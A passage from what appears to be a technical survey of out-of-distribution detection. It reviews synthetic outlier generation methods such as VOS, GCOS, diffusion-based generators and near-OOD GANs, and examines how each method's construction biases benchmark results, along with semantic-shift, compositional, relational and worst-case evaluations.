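Du and colleagues tested VOS on object detection, in which a network locates and names the objects in a photograph. With PASCAL VOC as the ID data and objects from MS-COCO as the outliers, VOS had an FPR95 of 47.5%, compared with 56.9% for the energy score without synthetic outliers and 60.9% for the boundary GAN. Its AUROC was 0.887, compared with 0.837 for both alternatives. VOS did not make the network worse at detecting ID objects.

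The threshold $\epsilon$ describes the placement poorly because its meaning depends on the scale of the features. If a network has 128 features, doubling all of them divides every density by $2^{128}$ but doesn't change which points are rare. The share of the Gaussian that lies in the tail is a clearer description.

The same share of extreme samples can lie far from the rest of the class or close to it, depending on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the most extreme 1 in 10,000 samples lie at least 3.6 times as far from the class mean as the median sample. In 128 dimensions, they start at only 1.24 times the median distance. The tail of a high-dimensional Gaussian is a thin layer just outside the bulk of the data, so VOS can keep very improbable vectors that are still quite close to the class.

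The rule also checks a vector's density only under the class it came from. If two classes overlap, a vector in the tail of one may be typical of the other, which is ID contamination in feature space. Requiring a density below $\epsilon$ under every class would prevent this, as far as the fitted Gaussians are accurate.

The bigger limitation for testing is that VOS produces no images, only vectors in the feature space of one network at one point in training. An autoencoder or a different classifier can't score these vectors, and a person can't inspect them visually.

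### Low-variance directions and a percentile shell

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that real features do not form neat Gaussian clouds and that Gaussian tails can therefore put outliers in irrelevant places. Their method, GCOS, also works in feature space, but it controls both the direction and the size of the step away from each class:

1. Find the principal components of the class's features, which are perpendicular directions $v_i$ with a variance $\lambda_i$ along each.
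2. Discard the high-variance directions that together explain 90% of the variance, and keep the rest.
3. Choose a kept direction $v$ and consider the points $\mu \pm \alpha v$, where $\mu$ is the class mean.
4. Compute the Mahalanobis score of held-out ID images from the class, and find the 95th and 99th percentiles.
5. Search for the two values of $\alpha$ at which the outlier's score equals those percentiles, then draw $\alpha$ uniformly between them.

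The score is

$$S(z) = \sum_i \frac{\big((z-\mu)^\top v_i\big)^2}{\lambda_i + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is now only a small constant that prevents division by zero. The region between the two percentiles is the shell. It is meant to exclude both outliers that nothing could separate from the ID data and outliers that are too easy to be useful.

For a Gaussian with 128 features, the number used in the main experiments, the 95th and 99th percentiles of $S$ are about 155 and 168. An outlier placed between these percentiles along a single direction has $S=\alpha^2/\lambda$, so it lies between 12.5 and 13.0 standard deviations from the mean in that direction and exactly at the mean in the other 127. ID features reach a score of 155 by being slightly unusual in many directions. By Mahalanobis score, the outlier is only just improbable, but a detector that checked each direction separately would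 easily detect it.

A variant of GCOS averages several low-variance directions into one. If it averages 100 directions of equal variance, the outlier is only about 1.25 standard deviations off in each, which is much less conspicuous. In the paper's ablations, this variant improved steadily as it averaged more directions.

The main experiments use four sets of collected outliers that resemble the ID data: digits in unfamiliar colours, unseen dog breeds, defective industrial parts, and retinal photographs of other diseases. The recoloured digits would count as ID under the object definition. The table gives AUROC for GCOS, VOS and NCIS, the diffusion-based method from *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

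| Outliers | VOS | NCIS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoloured digits | 0.947 | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.929 |
| Dog breeds | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| Industrial defects | 0.804 | 0.965 | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| Retinal diseases | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.792 | 0.766 |
| Average | 0.862 | 0.920 | 0.935 | 0.914 |

GCOS has the best average in the main comparison, but its five-run average is slightly below the NCIS figure. On the recoloured digits, its five-run mean is also below the VOS figure, and its FPR95 is 23.5% instead of 1.0%. Karzanov and Detyniecki give no five-run means for the other methods in this comparison, so the ranking of GCOS and NCIS is uncertain.

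GCOS changes the training loss as well as the placement of outliers. Comparing VOS with a version of GCOS that uses the VOS loss isolates the effect of placement. On retinal diseases, the new placement raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.801. On dog breeds it made almost no difference, and on recoloured digits AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.932. Across four standard outlier datasets for CIFAR-10, average AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.883. The advantage of low-variance directions therefore depends heavily on the data.

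In these experiments, Karzanov and Detyniecki varied the number of directions, the number of outliers per class, the covariance estimate and the 90% variance threshold, but always set the shell's bounds at the 95th and 99th percentiles. A shell between the 80th and 90th percentiles, or far outside the 99th, might work better or worse.

### Scores fixed by the shell

GCOS uses its outliers for training, but the same shell would be a tempting way to build a test set of "near" outliers. Suppose that a detector uses the same Mahalanobis score and that the ID test inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Every outlier then scores higher than 95% to 99% of the ID inputs, simply because the generator put it there. By the averaging identity,

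$$0.95 \le \text{AUROC} \le 0.99, \qquad \text{FPR95} = 0$$

FPR95 is zero because no outlier scores below the detector's threshold, the 95th percentile. In the 128-feature Gaussian example, drawing $\alpha$ uniformly gives an AUROC of about 0.974.

These results depend only on the chosen percentiles, so they don't measure how good the detector is. A network with random weights would get the same results, because the generator would calibrate the shell to that network's features. If the shell ran from the 90th to the 94th percentile, AUROC would be between 0.90 and 0.94, but FPR95 would be 100%. Moving the shell just above the 95th percentile would reduce FPR95 to 0%.

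In practice, the limits are less exact. The usual Mahalanobis detector takes the distance to the nearest class, which may not be the class the generator started from. The percentiles are also uncertain if there are few calibration images. The dog dataset has 1,394 training images in ten classes, or about 139 per class. Even if all the images in a class were used for calibration, only about seven would lie above the 95th percentile and one or two above the 99th.

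Other detectors have no such guarantee on these outliers so, as with placement by distance, comparing them with the Mahalanobis detector would be unfair.

### Steering a diffusion model

*GOOD* (October 2025), which is unrelated to a detector of the same name, generates improbable images instead of feature vectors. It uses Stable Diffusion, an existing text-to-image model, and needs no retraining. The prompt names an ID class, so the image starts out near the ID data. At each denoising step, the method

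1. estimates the finished image from the current noisy one,
2. gives that estimate to the ID classifier and computes an outlier score,
3. finds the small change to the image that would raise the score fastest, and
4. adds that change to the normal denoising step.

The method uses two scores in separate runs. The first is the distance to the $k$-th nearest ID image in feature space, which leads towards sparse regions and tends to produce realistic pictures with odd details, such as a cat with distorted fur. The second is meant to lower the image's likelihood and tends to make the whole picture more abstract.

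This "likelihood" is really the classifier's energy. *GOOD* defines a density from the logits,

$$p_\phi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Ordinary classifier training does not determine this density. If one adds the same function $c(x)$ to every logit, the predicted probabilities and the training loss stay the same, but the density is multiplied by $e^{c(x)}$ before normalisation. Since $c$ can be any reasonable function, two classifiers with identical predictions can disagree completely about which images are improbable. Energy is still a useful detector score, but a low $p_\phi(x)$ does not mean that a photograph is rare.

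For ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, *GOOD* generates 12,500 images with energy and 10,500 with the nearest-neighbour distance. The table gives its average results on four collected outlier datasets after training on these images.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, no synthetic outliers | 0.895 | 48.7% |
| NCIS | 0.933 | 33.9% |
| *GOOD* outliers, energy score | 0.928 | 30.8% |
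| *GOOD* outliers, combined score | 0.963 | 17.7% |

With the ordinary energy score, the *GOOD* outliers give a slightly better FPR95 than NCIS but a slightly worse AUROC. Most of the advantage over NCIS comes from the combined score, which mixes energy with nearest-neighbour distance at test time. The weight of each part depends on how much the distances in the whole test set differ from those of ID validation images, so an image's score can change with the other images in the test set. The method also needs a batch of inputs before it can score any of them, which is a drawback for a detector that must judge inputs one at a time.

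The images would also need careful inspection before being used as test outliers. A hen with a distorted comb is still a hen, so under the object definition it is ID. The energy detector would also have an unfair advantage, because the images were generated to raise that detector's score.

### Rescaling the diffusion score

The $\rho$-outlier measure of Mukherjee and colleagues uses a diffusion model's own density instead of a classifier's. To lower the average log-likelihood by at least $\rho$, the generator changes the diffusion score, $\nabla \log p(x)$, which is the direction in which density rises fastest. (This "score" is a vector and has nothing to do with a detector score.)

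The method follows from a short calculation. Reweighting the ID density $p$ by likelihood means multiplying it by some function $w$ of $\log p$:

$$q(x) = w(\log p(x))\,p(x)$$

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\nabla \log q(x) = \big[1 + c(\log p(x))\big]\,\nabla \log p(x), \qquad c(u) = \frac{d}{du}\log w(u)$$

Multiplying an existing diffusion model's score by a number lets the model generate outliers without retraining. If $c$ is constant, the outlier density $q$ is proportional to $p^{1+c}$, where $p$ is the model's original density. A negative $c$ flattens the density and makes improbable samples more common.

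To choose $c$, Mukherjee and colleagues approximate the distribution of ID log-likelihoods by that of a standard Gaussian, apart from a constant. In $n$ dimensions, this leads to

$$c_0 = \frac{1}{1+2\rho/n} - 1$$

For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 3,072, so a target of $\rho=50$ reduces the diffusion score by only about 3%, and $\rho=250$ reduces it by 14%. The sampler applies the full reduction only at the end of generation. At noise time $t$ it uses $c_0e^{-t}$, which is almost zero at the start, when the image is nearly pure noise.

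| Target shift $\rho$ | Realised shift |
|---|---|
| 50 | 71 |
| 100 | 123 |
| 150 | 179 |
| 200 | 263 |
| 250 | 342 |

The shift increases with the target but overshoots it by 19% to 42%. The approximate $e^{-t}$ schedule may be one reason. For a standard Gaussian, the printed sampling equation can be solved exactly, and the solution makes small shifts about twice as large as intended. The equation predicts a similar doubling for a 256-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, but in a test the measured shift was 0.56 for a target of 0.5, so the code may differ from the printed equation. Either way, detector results should be plotted against the measured shift.

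In the Gaussian approximation, the normal variation in log-likelihood has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/2}$, or about 39 for CIFAR-10. The smallest realised shift is 1.8 standard deviations and the largest is 8.7. A detector that used the same model's density would have an AUROC of about 0.90 at the smallest shift and close to 0.99 or higher at the others. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues report that samples at moderate settings still look like CIFAR-10 images.

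An exact reweighting stays within the ID support however large $\rho$ is, but the sampler is approximate, so its images may fall outside that support. A high AUROC on these samples would mostly show that the detector can recognise rare ID images. It would be weak evidence of how the detector handles outliers such as the SVHN house numbers, because their density can be higher than that of CIFAR-10 images and lowering the likelihood moves samples away from them.

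### The effect of dimension

The same change to the diffusion score can produce outliers that are barely detectable or almost impossible to miss, depending on the number of dimensions. Suppose the ID data follow a standard Gaussian, whose diffusion score is $-x$. Halving it gives $-x/2$, which is the diffusion score of a Gaussian with variance 2:

$$p(x) \propto e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2} \quad\longrightarrow\quad q(x) \propto e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/4}$$

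Let the detector score be the squared norm $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which ranks inputs in the same order as the negative log-likelihood. For ID inputs it follows a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, and for outliers it follows twice that distribution. If $A$ and $B$ are independent chi-square variables, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(2A > B)$$

In one dimension this equals $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt2 \approx 0.61$.

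| Dimensions | Shift in mean log-likelihood | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 78% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.86 | 48% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.9997 | 0.1% |

In one dimension, in-distribution (ID) inputs and outliers both cluster around zero and overlap heavily. In 100 dimensions, ID inputs lie about 10 from the mean, with a spread of only about 0.7, and outliers lie about 14 from it, with a spread of only about 1.0. Each coordinate still provides the same weak evidence, but the detector adds up the evidence from all 100.

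With $\rho$ fixed, outliers still become harder to detect as the dimension grows, because the same total shift is spread over more coordinates. A shift of 50 gives an AUROC of 0.9997 in 100 dimensions but about 0.81 in 3,072. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the ID log-likelihoods gives a more informative measure, just as dividing a distance by the typical nearest-neighbour distance gives a relative distance. By this measure, a shift of 50 is 7.1 standard deviations in 100 dimensions and 1.3 in 3,072.

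## Outliers that look familiar but mean something else

A distance or density gives one number for how unusual an image is, but an image can be unusual in two ways. It can look different from the ID data, or show something that belongs to no ID class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent. Suppose "gazelle" is an ID class and the training photographs show gazelles on grassland.

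| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | New photo of a gazelle on grassland | Photo of a deer on the same grassland |
| Looks different | Paper cut-out of a gazelle | Photo of a house number |

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the cut-out "shifted", the deer "near-OOD" and the house number "far-OOD". So their "near" means close in appearance but not in meaning. The cut-out is still in-distribution by the object definition.

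House numbers are a weak test because a detector can reject them without recognising anything. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects changes of appearance almost perfectly. A detector can't use this shortcut to reject the deer. Yang and colleagues found that detectors respond more to appearance than to class, even after controlling for distance. Recent detectors such as energy flagged artistic renditions of known classes more readily than photographs of new classes that were about equally far from the ID data in the feature space of an independently trained network.

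### Measuring meaning and appearance separately

Collections contain few images like the deer. Long, Zhang and colleagues counted them in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) using CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one feature space. They trained a matrix to split each CLIP feature vector into one half for meaning and one for appearance, using pairs of text prompts that differ only in the object or only in the style. In each half, they measured an image's shift as its distance to the tenth-nearest ID image.

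Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million photographs from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k, into eight levels of shift in meaning and eight levels of shift in appearance. Of the 856,255 photographs at the highest level for meaning, only 898 were at the lowest level for appearance. To fill such gaps, they generated 5,000 images for each of the 64 combinations, using prompts that paired class names with 51 styles. They assigned the levels from the prompts, so a finished image may belong in a different combination.

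The table shows how much AUROC changes, on average, with each additional level of shift. The classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k.

| Detector | Meaning, photos | Appearance, photos | Meaning, generated | Appearance, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +0.056 | −0.020 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| Mahalanobis | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.027 | +0.029 |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.066 | −0.022 | +0.033 | +0.017 |

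Among photographs, outliers with a less familiar appearance were slightly harder to detect. Long and colleagues think a mild change in appearance makes the object harder to recognise, while a drastic one, such as turning it into a paper cut-out, is enough to make the image an outlier. Only the generated images include many drastic changes, and on those the Mahalanobis detector responds to style as strongly as to meaning.

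Most detectors also did better on generated images than on photographs at the lowest levels of meaning shift. Long and colleagues attribute this to traces left by the image generator. If so, a test that compares generated outliers with real ID photographs will overstate how well these detectors recognise a change of meaning.

### A generator with two goals

Mukhoti and colleagues generate near-OOD images with a GAN, which needs a number for each axis. For appearance they use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the activations of two images at several layers of a pretrained network:

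$$\text{LPIPS}(x_1,x_2)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\,\lVert f^l(x_1)-f^l(x_2)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f^l(x)$ contains the activations at layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are that layer's height and width. The value is low for images that look alike.

For meaning they use the disagreement within an ensemble of $T$ classifiers, all trained on the ID data. If classifier $t$ predicts the probabilities $p_t$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even one, the mutual information (MI) is approximately

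$$\text{MI}(x)=H\Big[\tfrac1T\sum_t p_t\Big]-\tfrac1T\sum_t H[p_t]$$

The classifiers have all learned to recognise gazelles but not deer, so they should agree on a gazelle and may well disagree on a deer.

The generator minimises a loss, so a plus sign pushes a quantity down and a minus sign pushes it up:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{near}}=\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda_p\,\text{LPIPS}-\lambda_s\,\text{MI}$$

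$$\mathcal L_{\text{shifted}}=\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}-\lambda_p\,\text{LPIPS}+\lambda_s\,\text{MI}$$

The first loss is low for images that look like the training data but make the ensemble's members disagree. The second has the opposite signs and trains a network to alter existing photographs so that they look different but keep their class. Mukhoti and colleagues use these shifted images to test calibration, or how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. For the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16, the average mismatch rose from 3.6% on ordinary ImageNet images to 26.2% on shifted ones.

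For the near-OOD images, they set $\lambda_p=1$ and varied $\lambda_s$ from 0.5 to 3. They pooled the samples from all the resulting GANs and kept those whose MI fell within a window 0.4 wide. The window starts at the lowest value that minimises the overlap with held-out ID images. It is 0.1 to 0.5 for MNIST, 0.2 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10, and 0.4 to 0.8 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Checks and scores

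Mukhoti and colleagues checked both properties on CIFAR-10. They measured appearance with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and was not used in training. The generated outliers were much closer to CIFAR-10 than SVHN was, and slightly closer than CIFAR-100. To test meaning, they gave the images to a second ensemble, which mostly failed to predict the class each image came from. This evidence is weaker, because the ensemble would also fail to predict "cat" if the generator had turned a cat into a convincing dog, and that image would still be in-distribution. The paper doesn't report a human audit, which would have settled the matter.

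The main test used ImageNet. The table gives AUROC on the generated outliers and on four collected sets.

| Network and detector | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Textures | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, MSP | 0.821 | 0.598 | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.757 |
| ViT-B/16, energy | 0.920 | 0.700 | 0.960 | 0.979 | 0.842 |
| ViT-B/16, ensemble entropy | 0.951 | 0.756 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.881 |
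| ViT-L/16, MSP | 0.907 | 0.641 | 0.933 | 0.958 | 0.826 |
| ResNet-50, MSP | 0.528 | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.534 |

For the Vision Transformers, the generated outliers are harder than every collected set except Species. But Species is hard partly because it contains ID images, which made up 57% of Bitterwolf and colleagues' sample. Correcting for that share would raise the MSP result for ViT-B/16 from 0.598 to about 0.73, close to the 0.757 on generated outliers. The same correction gives an impossible 1.10 for ensemble entropy, so it cannot be accurate for every detector.

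Mukhoti and colleagues state that the generated set is harder than all the others except Species for every network and detector. But in five of twelve comparisons in their table, the two convolutional networks do slightly worse on ImageNet-O than on the generated set. These networks are not far above chance on any of the five sets, so the differences are small.

Some published numbers are also uncertain. For ViT-B/16 with MSP, the 2022 preprint of the paper reports 79.72% on generated outliers and 88.13% on ImageNet-O, while the 2023 version reports 75.72% and 82.13%. The decimals match, which may point to a copying error. The generated set is harder than ImageNet-O in both versions.

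The preprint also has results on smaller images. MNIST classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.99 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but only 0.64 to 0.73 on generated outliers. An ensemble of Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.966 on SVHN, 0.918 on CIFAR-100 and 0.865 on generated outliers. When trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the same architecture scored only 0.628 on generated outliers.

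### How the design affects the difficulty

The filter determines which kinds of outlier reach the test. The ImageNet ensemble has three classifiers, so a few simple cases show what its window of 0.4 to 0.8 (using natural logarithms) keeps.

| Predictions | MI | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| All three certain of "gazelle" | 0 | no |
| All three split evenly between "gazelle" and "impala" | 0 | no |
| Two certain of "gazelle", one of "impala" | 0.64 | yes |
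| Each certain of a different class | 1.10 | no |

The filter in the first row protects the test from ID contamination by removing most real gazelles. But it would also remove a deer that fooled all three classifiers, so, like other classifier filters, it removes the most convincing lookalikes too.

Moving the window would change the AUROC, but Mukhoti and colleagues used only one window for each dataset. The windows also aren't comparable across datasets, because MI cannot exceed $\log T$, which is 1.10 for the three ImageNet classifiers and 1.79 for the six used with CIFAR. As with distance, a curve of AUROC against MI would be more informative than one score.

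A second problem is that the generator is trained using classifiers much like those its images later test. It can raise MI by lowering the average entropy of the individual classifiers, so training rewards images on which each classifier is confident but the classifiers disagree. MSP fails on such images. On CIFAR, the six architectures in the generating ensemble are also the six convolutional architectures in the test, which may explain part of the low AUROC there.

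ImageNet provides a fairer test because the ensemble that generated the outliers consisted of three small convolutional networks and no Vision Transformers. The Vision Transformers still did much worse on the generated outliers than on OpenImage-O, so the difficulty isn't limited to the architectures used to generate them. Ensemble entropy was the best detector on all four collected sets as well as on the generated outliers, so there is no clear sign that it gained an unfair advantage from being the first term in the MI formula.

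The third problem is that a person cannot recognise an object in the ImageNet outliers, which consist of patches from the original class in an odd order. Mukhoti and colleagues answer that an outlier need not show a real object, as long as it differs in meaning and stays visually close to the training data. They add that detectors rank in much the same order on the generated set as on collected sets, but that is a separate question from whether an outlier should show a real object.

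Their answer is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a detector notices that familiar textures no longer form an object. A scrambled gazelle is an outlier by the object definition, and a detector should reject it. But the scrambled image no longer shows a recognizable object, while a deer is a recognizable object from a different class. A detector could learn to reject every scrambled image and still accept every deer, so the test gives little direct evidence of whether it can detect new classes.

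### Changing the object and keeping the background

Diffusion models can put a recognisable new object into an existing photograph. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a different group from the Yoon and colleagues cited earlier, call their method SONA. It could turn a photograph of a barn into an outlier with the label "airliner" as follows:

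1. Encode the photograph and add noise for a random number of steps, from 1 to 50.
2. At each denoising step, predict the noise with and without the label "barn". The places where the two predictions differ most carry the meaning, and the places where they differ least are background, or "nuisance".
3. Push the meaningful places away from "barn", and steer the background towards the original.
4. Add "airliner" in the places that matter most for the new label, leaving out the background found in step 2.

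If $\psi$ is the difference between the two noise predictions, and the masks $M_S$ and $M_N$ select the meaningful and background places, the guidance is

$$\Delta=-M_S^{\text{ID}}\,\psi_{\text{ID}}+M_N^{\text{ID}}\,\psi_{\text{ID}}+M_S^{\text{new}}\,(1-M_N^{\text{ID}})\,\psi_{\text{new}}$$

SONA trains a classifier using its images as auxiliary outliers, then tests the classifier's energy score on collected outliers. The ID data were 200 ImageNet classes, and the table gives the average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets close in meaning to ImageNet. Inpainting can also produce images near the class boundary, as in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

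| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| DreamOOD, which generates images from prompts alone | 0.806 |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 0.848 |
| SONA with the same guidance over the whole image | 0.829 |
| SONA without the term that keeps the background | 0.846 |
| Full SONA | 0.884 |

Guiding the whole image in the same way was barely better than using no outliers. Keeping the background raised AUROC by 0.038, which supports the idea that a classifier learns more about meaning from outliers when little else changes. The comparison with DreamOOD is less controlled because SONA also adds a loss term that separates each outlier's features from those of its source photograph. Without that term, SONA's AUROC was 0.872.

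SONA took its new labels from the other 800 ImageNet-1k classes, which may have helped on SSB-hard. In the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, 41.6% of SSB-hard images showed an ImageNet-1k object, and most of those objects probably belong to these 800 classes. Compared with training on no outliers, SONA raised AUROC by 0.072 on SSB-hard but by only 0.036 on NINCO, which excludes all ImageNet-1k objects. The overlap is unlikely to explain most of the gain, though, because the average was still 0.873 when the labels came from LAION, a general collection of captioned web images.

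SONA images could also serve as test outliers, but those made with very little noise may still show the barn and would need to be checked. Every SONA image has also passed through a diffusion model, so the ID images should pass through the same model. Otherwise, a detector could separate the two sets by the traces the model leaves.

### Familiar parts in the wrong place

An object can also be an outlier because of how its parts fit together. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated objects with one part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. They used the image generator FLUX.2-9B and asked for "a surreal industrial design prototype" of each object. For the ID images, they used the same prompt and random seed but asked for the part in its normal position, so both groups have the same style and generator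 traces. They then removed images in which the part itself looked different or the object had fallen apart.

They also built a test from real photographs by regrouping ImageNet classes that share parts, such as tricycle, unicycle and mountain bike. They use each class in a group as ID in turn, with the others as outliers. In the table below, MCM is a version of MSP that uses CLIP to compare the image with class names.

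| Detector | Generated, AUROC | Generated, FPR95 | Regrouped photos, AUROC | Regrouped photos, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.545 | 95.5% | 0.688 | 78.0% |
| Energy | 0.591 | 93.8% | 0.655 | 82.1% |
| ViM | 0.763 | 55.4% | 0.556 | 89.3% |
| CoOD | 0.942 | 46.4% | 0.754 | 66.7% |

CoOD, their own detector, locates an object's parts, matches them to those in reference ID images, and measures how well the positions line up. The generator changes the position of a part, so the test suits CoOD very well, and CoOD's lead shrinks on the regrouped photographs. ViM's ranking relative to MCM and energy reverses between the two tests. The photographs differ in more than the arrangement of parts, so this reversal doesn't show which test is the better guide.

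MCM's result is close to chance, but whether that is a failure depends on the definition of an outlier. A cup with its handle on the inside is arguably still a cup, so it would be ID under the object definition. It is an outlier if the detector is meant to catch objects that could not work or should not exist, as in factory inspection.

The same question arises for whole objects. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, show a picture of a dog and a shark in the ocean, where "dog" is an ID class and "shark" is not. An ordinary classifier made its prediction from the dog alone, with 52.9% confidence. Their model makes separate predictions for several parts of the scene and combines them, which lowered the confidence to 20.8%. Under the object definition, this picture is ID because it contains a dog, however unlikely the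 combination.

### Familiar pictures with the wrong caption

In a relational outlier, every part is ordinary and only the pairing is wrong. Suppose one photograph shows a dog to the left of a bicycle and another shows a dog to the right of one. Swapping their captions produces two outliers without changing the images or the text. Zhou and Xiang (2026), in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, build their test from such swaps. They keep a block of two images and two captions only if the dataset's annotations confirm that both swapped captions are false.

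Let $s(u,v)$ be a model's score for how well image $u$ matches caption $v$, where higher means a better match. For each block, the test computes

$$\Delta=\big[s(u_1,v_1)-s(u_1,v_2)\big]+\big[s(u_2,v_2)-s(u_2,v_1)\big]$$

The model passes if $\Delta$ is positive, and a tie counts as half. Some detectors score the image and caption separately and add the results, giving a score of the form $a(u)+b(v)$. For example, a detector might only penalize long captions or dark photographs. Each $a$ and each $b$ then appears in $\Delta$ once with a plus and once with a minus, so $\Delta$ is exactly zero and the accuracy is 0.5.

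For example, suppose a correct match adds 1 to the score, but the second caption contains a rare word that subtracts 5. The correct pairs score 1 and −4, and the swapped pairs score 0 and −5. The ordinary AUROC over these four pairs is 0.75, because the correct pair at −4 ranks below the swapped pair at 0. The block test gives $\Delta=(1+5)+(-4-0)=2$, so the model passes.

Zhou and Xiang tested CLIP on photographs from COCO. The "trained probe" in the table is a small model fitted to CLIP's image and text features. In all these blocks, both images contain both objects mentioned, so a model cannot pass just by detecting that an object is missing.

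| What the swap makes false | CLIP | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, both objects present | 0.536 | 0.505 |
| Above or below | 0.527 | 0.659 |
| Relation between the same two objects | 0.495 | 0.599 |
| Relative size | 0.763 | 0.787 |

CLIP scored between 0.997 and 1.000 on blocks where the captions describe broadly different scenes, but it barely beat guessing when a caption was wrong only about left and right. The probe did no better on left and right, which suggests that CLIP's features contain little usable information about that distinction. The probe did improve on above and below, so the features contained some information about that distinction, but CLIP's own similarity score barely reflected it.

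These accuracies are not AUROCs, and a deployed detector would usually do worse than they suggest. It scores one image with one caption, so it cannot cancel the effect of a rare word by comparing four pairs. That comparison also cancels only effects that belong to the image or the caption alone, so a model could still pass some blocks by learning which objects usually appear together. Missing annotations are another risk when a swapped caption is assumed to be false because an object is absent. If the object is present but unlabelled, the caption may be true, which would make the supposed outlier ID.

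A final experiment shows how a less careful test can mislead. Zhou and Xiang trained a model on false examples that each began with a sentence labeling them as out of distribution. On validation data with the same marker, the model's AUROC was 0.9998, and a probe given only the text reached 1.0000. Despite its near-perfect AUROC, the model misclassified about one in eight unmarked blocks. Its accuracy on them was 0.882, compared with 0.927 for a model trained directly on $\Delta$. The marker may not have caused that gap, because a model trained on unmarked blocks with the ordinary loss reached only 0.885.

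## Tests that look for failures instead of an average

An average over outliers can improve while the worst failures remain. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer on NINCO, their set of natural outliers for ImageNet-1k. Using the largest raw logit instead of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) cut the mean FPR95 over the 64 classes from 51.9% to 37.8%, mostly through gains on the easier classes. The detector still accepted 99% of Galápagos fur seals, and its error rate on the two-toed amphiuma, a salamander, rose from 76% to 91%.

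Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) warned in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that testing with only two datasets can give optimistic results, and they added a third. Even with more datasets, someone who relies on the detector may also want to know how badly it can fail on a given kind of outlier and whether it passes every basic check.

In the notation of the averaging identity, an ordinary test and a worst-case test compute

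$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[F_{\text{ID}}(f(x))\big], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{x\in\mathcal T} F_{\text{ID}}(f(x))$$

where $F_{\text{ID}}(f(x))$ is the share of ID inputs that score lower than $x$. The average needs a distribution of outliers $Q$, which nobody knows. The worst case needs only a family of outliers $\mathcal T$, and it ignores how often each member occurs.

The family has to be limited, because adding members can lower the minimum score but never raise it. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites a theorem that no method can learn to detect every possible outlier perfectly from ID data alone. If the family included every possible image, every detector would probably score very badly, and the test would not separate good detectors from bad ones.

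### Searching a family of outliers

Yoon and colleagues (the 2022 group, not the makers of SONA) call their worst-case test Evaluation-via-Generation. A generator $g$ turns a short code $z$ into an image, and the family is every image it can produce. They built three kinds of family from SVHN house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

- **Affine changes** rotate an SVHN photograph by up to 45°, shift it by up to 10 pixels in each direction, scale it by 0.9 to 1.5 and shear it by up to 30°.
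- **Colour changes** alter its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- **GAN images** come from StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on SVHN. Its code is a point on a sphere in 64 dimensions.

The affine and colour tests search a separate family for each of 5,000 SVHN photographs. The GAN test runs 5,000 searches of the same family. Each search works as follows:

1. Pick a random code, generate its image and get the detector score.
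2. Propose a nearby code by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Move there if the new image has a lower detector score. If its score is higher by $\Delta$, move there with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, and otherwise stay.
4. After 2,000 steps, keep the lowest-scoring image visited.

This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, and in the long run it visits codes in proportion to

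$$p_f(z) \propto e^{-f(g(z))/T}$$

so it spends most of its time on images that the detector rates as ID. Yoon and colleagues rescale the scores so that the ID scores have a standard deviation of 1, and they set $T=1$. The search then takes a step that raises the score by one standard deviation 37% of the time. These uphill steps let it leave a local minimum. In a comparison on affine changes, a method that adjusted one parameter at a time got stuck.

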